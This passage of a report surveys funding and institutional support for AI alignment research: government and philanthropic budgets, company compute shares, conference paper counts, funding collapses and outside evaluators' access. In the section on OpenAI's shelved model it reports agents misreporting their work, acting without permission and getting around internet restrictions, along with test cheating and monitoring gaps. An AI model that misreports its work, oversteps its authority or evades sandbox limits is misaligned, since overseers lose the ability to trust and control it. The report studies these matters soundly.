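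Britain also has ARIA, an agency for high-risk research, which set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI program. The program aims to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do in a particular use. Its goal is broadly similar to that of the security kernel Schell wanted in the 1970s.

Canada promised its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years. In late 2025, Australia announced A$29.9 million for its own. Both have duties besides alignment research.

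In the United States, the NSF offered $20 million for research on safe learning systems across 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy, so not all of it was public money. DARPA's SABER red-teaming program could also produce useful methods. Any total for the two agencies would depend on which grants count as alignment research, and the history of DPO and sparse autoencoders suggests that some grants made for other purposes will also prove useful for alignment.

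### What companies disclose

Anthropic has published one of the few figures on a company's own safety effort. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers report how they divide their computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic spent on AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026.

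The estimate gives a percentage but not the total amount. If Anthropic spent $5 billion a year on computing for research, 6% would be $300 million, a little less than Coefficient committed in 2025. If it spent $1 billion, the figure would be $60 million. The estimate also covers only one week, which may be unrepresentative, and the company decided what counted as safety. But Anthropic pointed out that safety research often needs less computing than training a leading model, so the share of researchers' time could be much higher than 6%.

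Safety research is also hard to separate from product development. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because it has both public benefit and commercial value. The training used for OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, improved both how well the model followed instructions and how well it sold.

Outsiders have therefore tried to estimate company spending from the number of employees. One estimate, updated in early 2025, was that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture together spent $32 million a year on safety, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. For Anthropic, it assumed 164 employees, of whom 10 to 40 worked on safety at a cost of about $600,000 each.

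Anthropic had 5,300 employees by November 2026. If the same share of them worked on safety at the same cost, the company would spend between $190 million and $780 million a year, or from about half to more than twice Coefficient's commitments in 2025. This range is a guess, because a company growing so quickly may hire mostly salespeople and product engineers. The estimate also leaves out most computing costs.

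### How many papers are about safety

Paper counts are a useful check on funding figures because they include research that no safety funder paid for. One tally covers every main-conference paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. Its 2026 figures do not yet include NeurIPS.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
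| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold, but the conferences themselves grew more than fourfold. Safety's share of the papers rose about 25-fold.

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four categories: AI safety, ethics and fairness, general capabilities, or a group that combines truthfulness, reliability and explainability. The categories overlap. A paper on why an image classifier made a mistake could count as explainability, while similar research on a language model could count as safety interpretability.

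This could inflate the growth, because authors now have more reason to mention safety or alignment in an abstract. In 2019 they might have called the same research robustness. Researchers also now submit to conferences the kind of work they once published only as blog posts, and it looks like new research in a count of conference papers.

The growth rate is especially sensitive to missed papers because the starting number is small. If the model missed nine safety papers in 2019, the true number was 18 and the share grew about 12-fold instead of 25-fold. But even if it missed a few dozen, safety would still have gone from a tiny part of these conferences to a substantial one, with most of the increase after 2023.

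Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Together they make up almost half. Adversarial robustness has 298 papers, red teaming has 286, and scalable oversight, which includes debate, has 164.

A search of the papers in the tally also linked about 600 of them, roughly a quarter, to a list of safety organizations and funders. The share with such a link fell from five of the nine safety papers in 2019 to 150 of the 954 papers with available text, or 16%, in 2026. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to explain the fall.

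Most of the growth is therefore coming from people outside the organized safety field, whose salaries probably come from ordinary university budgets, public grants and companies. This partly supports Leech's argument that academics contribute a lot to safety, though a count of papers doesn't measure how useful their work is. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in by far the most papers, 120. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, is acknowledged in 10, and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

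### Companies and universities

The share of papers credited to companies depends heavily on whether the count includes every paper with a company author or only those a company led. Google DeepMind researchers are authors on 107 of the safety papers in the conference tally but led only 42. MATS, a training program that pairs new researchers with mentors, led 48. Company employees often advise such projects, so some of the company contribution is a few hours a week of an expert's time.

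In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

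Papers can have authors at several institutions, so the researchers also divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half the citations. Counted this way, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'.

The companies' papers were far more influential, as measured by citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI research, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers averaged 22.

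A few famous papers account for much of the citation gap. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data lacked the InstructGPT paper's 13,000 citations. The study counted 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's generative AI research, and including that paper would have raised the total by almost three quarters. The gap is real, and probably larger than they measured, but it is a poor guide to how often a typical company paper is cited.

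The comparison also leaves out every other university, including Montreal, Oxford and Heidelberg, which all contributed to the methods in this history. The ratio of two university papers to one company paper therefore applies only to the selected institutions. It also excludes research that companies don't publish. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because it had begun holding back research for competitive reasons.

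Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives steer company research toward testing and aligning models before release and away from studying harm afterward. Their evidence for the first part is good, since company research is concentrated in those areas while universities do most of the work on bias. For harm after release, they searched titles and abstracts for terms about subjects such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Universities neglected these subjects almost as much, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation.

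### Donors with shares in AI companies

Much of the philanthropic money for alignment research has links to the companies that also fund it, so philanthropy is not a fully independent alternative to company funding. Anthropic named five investors in its first funding round in 2021, and four of them now support AI safety research themselves or through a foundation. Jaan Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Dustin Moskovitz is one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, and Eric Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. The fourth is the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic.

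People who invested in Anthropic in 2021 may no longer own their shares. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Their spokesperson did not name the nonprofit. The transfer removes a personal conflict of interest, but the money available for charity still depends on Anthropic's share price. The original investments by Tallinn, Schmidt and Macroscopic are on record, but the size of any current stake is unclear.

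The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct connection, because it owns a large stake in OpenAI and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs its AI resilience work. The largest exception is the cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

These links don't mean that donors protect the companies. Tallinn's grant priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, all of which could cost Anthropic money. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence of Coefficient's independence, because OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor. A better test would be whether donors with Anthropic shares pay for equally tough investigations of Anthropic.

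A fall in AI share prices could reduce donations and lead AI companies to cut their own research at the same time. Suppose a donor has $10 billion in AI shares and gives away 5% of their value each year. If the shares lose 60% of their value, annual giving falls from $500 million to $200 million.

Anthropic's stock market listing has made this more important. Its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledges at about $79.4 billion, using the price from the company's last private funding round. Pollard used the price at the November listing and valued them at $112 billion, which is 41% more, although the founders had not increased their pledges.

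One percent of the higher figure would be $1.1 billion, about what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. But Anthropic's October filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders haven't settled when they will give or to whom. They could choose global health or poverty instead. They can also give without losing control of the company. Sataua reported that each founder can give away 98% of the shares held at the time of the listing and still help decide how to cast the founders' combined 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

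Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund if shareholders approve. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the listing's $1.5 trillion valuation. The company has said the fund might donate to nonprofits, pay groups of people directly or help workers affected by AI, but it did not name any alignment program.

Anthropic's employees may give sooner than the founders, and the company matches their gifts of shares with more shares. However, many employees can't sell or donate most of their stock until spring 2027.

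## What happened when funders and companies changed course

Donors and companies have withdrawn support for alignment research, sometimes within days. The largest philanthropic loss came in November 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX wiped out the fortune built on it.

### The FTX Future Fund

The exchange was FTX, whose head, Sam Bankman-Fried, had led Anthropic's second funding round. FTX's charitable arm launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, with AI safety as one of several causes. The fund planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. It reported 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, by the end of June.

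The fund's staff resigned together on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported that the staff expected the fund to be unable to honor many of the grants it had committed. Researchers who had already received their grants might have been holding money that belonged to FTX's customers. Christiano, who had left OpenAI to start the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, announced that the center would return its $1.25 million grant.

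After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited grantees left without funding to apply to it instead. But it also paused most new commitments in related areas while it decided how much stricter to be about grants, now that there was one large funder instead of two. The collapse therefore also affected people who had never applied to FTX.

FTX's collapse did much less harm to Anthropic than to nonprofits that relied on FTX grants. FTX had paid about $500 million for Anthropic shares, and Anthropic kept the cash. The bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. A company that sells shares gets the money immediately, whereas a nonprofit with a multiyear grant depends on its funder surviving until the last payment.

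Total funding recovered fairly quickly. Open Philanthropy alone committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024, more than the low end of the Future Fund's plan for all its causes. If the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, commits over $1 billion in 2026, matching the high end will have taken about four years. Safety papers at the main machine learning conferences also kept increasing through 2023 and 2024. These totals don't show how many individual projects ended, since a researcher who lost a grant and took an ordinary programming job would not appear in them.

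At least one member of the fund's staff, Leopold Aschenbrenner, went on to work on alignment at OpenAI. He is a named contributor to the company's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published eight months after the collapse.

### An institute that wasn't allowed to raise money

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, initially for three years, to study large questions about humanity's future. Its donors included Elon Musk, who gave £1 million for AI research in 2015, according to the student newspaper Cherwell. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, stopped it from hiring or raising funds. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The dates of the founding, the faculty's decisions and the closure come from the institute's closing statement.

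According to the Oxford Times, Bostrom blamed "death by bureaucracy" and pointed out that most of the institute's researchers weren't philosophers, even though it belonged to the philosophy faculty. In its final report, the institute also admitted that it had put too little effort into university politics. These explanations all come from the institute's side, and Oxford gave no reason in its public statement.

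The institute's slow decline gave people time to leave. The Decoder noted that the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute, became independent. This happened in 2021, three years before the closure. Owain Evans, who co-wrote the institute's 2021 paper on AI systems that don't lie, later started a research nonprofit in Berkeley. In its statement, the institute said that AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and specialized academic centers now pursue its topics. It has an obvious interest in describing its legacy this way, but the claim fits the debate technique, which Irving and colleagues discussed at an institute retreat before 2018 and which a British government body later studied.

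The closure is weak evidence about technical methods, because none of the seven in this history originated at the institute. It is better evidence about universities as hosts, because an institute that replaces a lost donor still needs its faculty's permission to employ people.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and run it on a huge scale. Its research topics included using AI to help judge other AI, automating interpretability, and deliberately training misaligned models to check that its tests would catch them.

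OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". One person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that nobody ever specified how much the team would get each year. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips, the team might get 20,000 of them every year, 5,000 a year for four years, or 1,000 a year at first and most of the rest in the final year. The promise also covered only the computing OpenAI had secured by 2023, so if OpenAI's computing grew fivefold, the promised 20% would be only 4% of the new total.

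Even on a generous reading, the team seems to have received far less than it expected. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never got close to 20%, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. They spoke anonymously, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Most of Kahn's sources said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman and Altman returned within days, but one said the trouble had started earlier.

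Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team ten months after announcing it, reassigning about 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) described the work as folded into broader research. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would focus more on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to work on much the same problems. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence the following month. OpenAI's study of sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 also came out in June, with both men among its authors, so OpenAI appeared from its publications to have an active interpretability program just after the team behind it had gone. More people left that summer. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial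 general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) had left.

Work on these questions therefore continued, mostly at a competitor. The promised computing power did not move with the people, and no other organization publicly took over the commitment to provide it.

### Reorganizations up to 2026

OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff several times since, and some of these changes mattered less for alignment research than they sounded. OpenAI created a "mission alignment" team in 2024 and disbanded it in early 2026. The team had seven employees and promoted the company's mission of benefiting humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. All seven moved to other teams.

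The changes in July 2026 affected technical work more directly. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Glaese had been a lead author of DeepMind's paper on Sparrow, the chatbot trained on written rules. Putting a safety researcher in charge of both research and safety could give safety more influence over how OpenAI trains its models, but it also leaves fewer people whose only job is to object.

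The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of that month. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) shows that both sides agree that separate leaders now handle risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that these leaders report to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree mainly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

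### The model OpenAI didn't release

Two months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a major product, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It had planned to release the model in October, probably in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

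GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to act without the user's permission, sometimes even using outside tools when this might be unsafe. 凤凰网's *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布GPT-6.1 Astra新模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal report, includes Jain's explanation of the tradeoff. OpenAI wants a model that stays within its authority but doesn't give up at the first obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily, and the same persistence may have made it more willing to overstep.

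The decision was expensive, and it became public the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company has often launched products. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models the week before, after an agent got around its internet restrictions and sent a query to a public chatbot. A new monitoring system flagged the incident within 15 minutes.

This is good evidence that companies have a commercial reason to keep some alignment research. Few customers want an agent that lies about its work or acts without permission. If failing an alignment test can stop a release, research that helps the next model pass is worth paying for. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and it cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests. Gray Swan's tests differ from OpenAI's own, but the result suggests that OpenAI improved the model's behavior rather than only lowering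 its standard for release.

The reason for OpenAI's decision may not last. OpenAI made it after a summer of news about out-of-control AI agents, when a bad release could have brought lawsuits or regulation. A company under less scrutiny might release a similar model, and OpenAI sets its own standard for what is good enough.

It also protects only certain research. Testing, monitoring and training against failures that customers notice are fairly well protected, which matches the emphasis Altman and Brockman described in 2024. No product yet needs methods for supervising systems far more capable than today's. Research on harms to people other than the customer is also poorly protected. Strauss and colleagues found that, among the companies and universities they studied, only academic researchers still paid attention to ethics and bias. Companies also have little commercial reason to publish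 what they learn, especially if it makes a product look bad.

### Papers that stay inside the company

Google DeepMind is the clearest example of a company that reportedly restricted publication while continuing the research. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One person said DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like an attack on OpenAI. Someone close to the company denied that it blocks papers about security flaws.

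The limits don't seem to have stopped safety papers in general. Google DeepMind had just published its unflattering results on sparse autoencoders, and later in 2025 its researchers co-wrote the paper on prover-estimator debate and released Gemma Scope 2. A company may see little competitive risk in such work. But safety and capability research are often hard to separate. RLHF made language models both safer and much more useful, so an embargo on strategic research might well have covered it.

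Even a six-month publication delay can distort the history of a method. Two groups published on sparse autoencoders within weeks of each other in 2023. If either had been under an embargo, the other would have looked like the sole inventor, and researchers elsewhere might have spent months repeating finished work.

### Canceled grants and a smaller budget request

In April 2025 the NSF canceled more than 400 active research grants. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration, put the savings at $233 million, about 2.6% of the agency's $9 billion budget for 2024. Miller and Zimmer (2025), in *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards*, reported that recipients could not appeal. The number of canceled grants later rose well above a thousand.

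The agency said it was ending grants that no longer fit its priorities, including those on diversity and misinformation, and most of the early cancellations were in education research. The cuts were not aimed at alignment, but they did affect some AI work. Casey Fiesler, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for teaching people about AI, and suspected that the word "misinformation" in its summary was the reason.

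At the same time, NSF favored AI as a subject. It reports that in 2025 it announced $100 million for AI research institutes, in partnership with industry, and connected more than 600 research teams to shared computing and data. The institutes' topics include drug development, new materials and AI literacy, which was the subject of Fiesler's canceled grant. Alignment isn't among the listed topics, though shared computing could help academics study open-weight models.

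The administration also asked Congress to cut the agency's 2026 budget to $3.9 billion, less than half the 2024 level. Congress rejected most of the cut and provided about $8.75 billion in January 2026, but by then universities had spent much of a year not knowing whether they could afford new students.

The change most relevant to alignment may be in fellowships. The agency offered 1,000 new graduate fellowships in April 2025, about half the usual number, and added 500 in June. Earlier fellowships had supported Knox and Stone's work on human trainers, Jia and Liang's misleading reading tests, and Ethan Perez, who worked on red teaming and written feedback. Nobody could have known in advance that those students would be the ones who mattered, and any damage from the missing fellowships will be hard to see for years.

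### The US institute drops "safety"

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, and it opened within the government's standards agency. Christiano became its head of AI safety in 2024. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The center's new mission gave priority to national security, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and to helping American companies compete. The center was also to look for back doors and covert malicious behavior in foreign adversaries' AI systems, and that September it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It kept working with American developers on voluntary tests, but with less emphasis on whether their models might pursue goals the developers didn't intend.

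The new name by itself is weak evidence of a change in direction. Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name in February 2025, and five months later that institute opened the Alignment Project. The budget and the list of risks to study are better evidence.

### Which losses lasted

The collapse of FTX, the closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the breakup of OpenAI's Superalignment team mainly led researchers to change employers. Well-known researchers found new jobs within weeks or months and kept working on the same questions. Less prominent grantees are harder to trace, so this account probably makes recovery look easier than it was.

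Some work did end. The NSF's cancellations stopped projects partway through with no appeal, although none of the reported examples was an alignment project. Some recipients of the Future Fund's unpaid grants probably never found another funder. OpenAI's four-year plan also ended as a funded program, but Leike and others continued parts of it elsewhere. At Google DeepMind, the reported limits on publishing delayed or stopped papers, but probably not the research behind them.

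The quick recoveries all happened while the field was growing. When FTX failed, Open Philanthropy still had money, and when OpenAI broke up its team, Anthropic was hiring. None of these events shows what would happen if the main donors and several AI companies cut back at once.

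## What each method needs to continue without the companies

If AI companies lost interest in a method, other researchers might need computing, model weights, human or AI judgments, specialist staff and access to unreleased models to continue it. Theoretical work needs little besides specialists. Experiments on open-weight models need computing and usually judgments, but they don't require a company's permission, though tests of the strongest systems often do.

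### What research on each method requires

| Method | Computing and weights | Judgments | Specialist staff | Question that may need an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Weights to retrain, a lot of computing | Thousands of human or AI comparisons | Reinforcement learning engineers, people who manage labelers | Does it work when a model can mislead its raters? |
| DPO | Weights to retrain, much less computing | The same comparisons, often from public datasets | Few | Does it work as well on the largest models? |
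| Constitutional AI | Weights to retrain, plus a capable model as judge | Mostly AI judgments, with human checks | People who can write and test principles | Do the strongest models follow their principles when nobody is testing them? |
| Debate | None for theory, prompts or weights for experiments | Judges who know less than the debaters | Complexity theorists, people who run studies with human participants | Does it help when the debaters reason far better than the judge? |
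| Interpretability | Weights, usually modest computing | Few | People who can trace circuits and design interventions | Do the explanations hold in the strongest models? |
| Sparse autoencoders | Weights, a lot of computing to train large ones but little to use free ones | Mostly AI-written descriptions of features | The same people | Do stronger models have features that weaker ones lack? |
| Red teaming | Prompts are enough, but weights allow more kinds of attack | Human or AI graders | Experts in security, biology and chemistry | What can a model do before its release? |

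Theory is the easiest work to continue without the companies, because it costs little more than salaries. The Stanford group could derive DPO from published formulas, and three university researchers could repair a debate theorem from Google DeepMind and the UK institute without access to any model.

University researchers already run many experiments on open-weight models. A company can stop releasing weights, but in practice it can't take back copies people have downloaded. Judgments are also fairly easy to replace. Researchers can reuse public comparisons, have a model make new ones, or pay people to make them. The NYU debate study needed only 19 participants.

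The strongest systems are harder to study. Anyone can pay to prompt a commercial model, which is enough for most red teaming and debate experiments. But this access doesn't allow activation patching, and it allows only the retraining that the company chooses to sell. Only a company's staff and invited outsiders can use its unreleased models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, covers an internal model, called Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than anything Anthropic had released by mid-July.

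Experiments on weaker models can't fully replace this access. Anthropic says its own assessment is limited partly because relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and because models might recognize tests more often than the company believes. A university group could study test recognition in an open-weight model, but its results might not apply to Model 2.

### The cost of working like an OpenAI researcher

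Researchers increasingly use AI systems to do their work as well as studying them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. If five university researchers did the same for 220 working days, the cost would be

$$5 \times 220 \times \$2{,}400 = \$2.64 \text{ million}$$

This amount is about seven times the average grant of $370,000 in Schmidt Sciences' 2025 program, and it doesn't include salaries. It would also pay for about 43,000 Atari runs like those of 2017, at $61 each for computing and human comparisons. One researcher's AI use for a day costs as much as the computing for 96 of those runs, at $25 each.

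The figure has changed too quickly to be a good basis for a long-term budget. The investor Tunguz, using OpenAI's data, put the median at $14 a day in late March and above $600 by mid-August. The same five researchers would have needed $15,400 a year at the March rate and $660,000 at the August rate. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found growth at about the same speed. In August, a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, which would come to $7.7 million a year for five people.

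A university group could probably manage with much less. OpenAI's researchers use the company's own models, and the company doesn't pay list prices to run them. Much of their work involves very large training runs and software for serving customers, which a group studying debate or small models doesn't need. Such a university group could run cheaper open-weight models for routine work, and it can often accept slower progress because it has no product to release.

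Research output also doesn't grow in proportion to AI use. In October, OpenAI's agents received research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and completed an estimated 46% of them without help. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code to serve models.

Even at a tenth of OpenAI's rate, the group would need $264,000 a year, which would use up most of a $370,000 grant before any spending on staff or GPU experiments. Theory and small interpretability projects could continue on much less. To compete with a company at using thousands of agents to search for new alignment methods, a university group would need a different kind of funder.

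### Open models and public computers

Open-weight models are the most useful substitute for company access. The best ones come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best public models, and further behind unreleased ones. This delay matters little for DPO or for learning how a common circuit works, but it could matter a great deal for studying failures that first appear in the strongest models.

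Researchers who use open-weight models still depend on companies, because most of these models come from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others. If every company stopped releasing weights, the Allen Institute's Olmo models and Switzerland's Apertus would still be available. Researchers could continue to develop most methods on those models, but the gap between them and the systems people use would probably widen.

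Running large open-weight models also requires expensive hardware. A model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, enough to fill ten graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The NSF-funded National Deep Inference Fabric, led by David Bau's group at Northeastern University, lets researchers share that hardware. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer and sends it to a shared machine, which runs the model, makes the requested change to its activations and returns the results. This is nearly ideal for activation patching, but it doesn't help with closed models unless a company provides the weights.

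The US National AI Research Resource has a broader purpose, giving academics access to computing, data and models. Technology companies donated part of what it offered during its pilot phase, and NSF is now making it more permanent. Jamison (2026) reported in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* that the University of California, San Diego, and the University of Texas at Austin will jointly run its operations center.

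In August 2026 NSF also announced a $100 million program for regional computing hubs, to be built with state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists. The program will support ten hubs at first, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026). If the hubs shared the money equally, each would get $10 million. That would pay for a year of AI use by fewer than four five-person groups at OpenAI's October rate. It would be enough for many experiments with open-weight models, but nowhere near enough to train a leading one. The hubs will serve every scientific field, so alignment researchers will have to compete for time with chemists and biologists.

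### What an outside reviewer can check

Researchers need a company's permission to study its unreleased models, because no public computer gives access to them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had more of this access than most. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

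An outsider can find mistakes even in a short review. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the sample was small and that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field. Some of that evidence was available only because Opus 4.6 had already been released, so it would not exist for an unreleased model.

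METR's October 2026 review of a later Anthropic report shows the limits more clearly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers could check whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions and compare the internal version with the public one, but they couldn't check whether Anthropic had left out unfavorable evidence.

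Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the internal version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

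Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, though it redacted nothing. It has since changed its terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

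METR's greater access hasn't always given the public more evidence. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used extensive private data to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one Сизов described. METR reported that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

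This is useful evidence from a group that was willing to disagree with the company. But readers have to trust METR's judgment, because they can't examine most of what it saw. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

Evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access to models, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Money is easier to find than access. METR (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. A foundation or government could easily pay that, but it couldn't buy access to a model if the company refused.

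### Four ways support could shrink

If AI companies cut their alignment research, they would probably still keep most of RLHF, DPO and red teaming, because customers want models that follow instructions and are hard to misuse. Universities could continue interpretability and sparse autoencoder research on open-weight models, and the Allen Institute could continue work on training. Debate research would be little affected, since no company uses debate at scale and the UK institute and Irving's new group, Resolution, could continue the work. Constitutional AI would continue on smaller models. We can be very confident that work could continue outside the leading companies, because people there already do all of it.

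Research on the strongest systems would suffer most. Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat its circuit study on a new Claude model without the company's help. Philanthropists could hire some of the researchers who lost their jobs, but not enough to replace several companies' teams. If each researcher cost $600,000 a year, plus $528,000 for AI at OpenAI's October rate, the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 would pay for about 310 researchers, close to the low end of a rough guess at the size of Anthropic's safety staff alone.

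If companies continued the research but stopped publishing it, every method would survive somewhere, but outsiders would find it harder to build on the companies' work. Constitutional AI would be affected most, because outsiders couldn't compare a model's behavior with unpublished principles. Work on DPO and RLHF could continue with existing public data, though that data would gradually become outdated. Researchers who changed jobs would take some knowledge with them, as Olah and Irving did, although confidentiality agreements limit what they can share. Outsiders could be fairly sure that companies still used these methods, but they couldn't be as sure that the methods still worked.

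A fall in AI share prices could reduce philanthropy and the companies' own research budgets at the same time. Debate would be at greater risk in that case, since it has no commercial use and Resolution depends on a large grant from Coefficient. The UK institute and a few theorists with university salaries could continue the work on a small scale. Independent evaluators such as METR would also have trouble replacing lost donations, particularly if they refused money from the companies they evaluate. Interpretability research would continue at universities, but probably more slowly.

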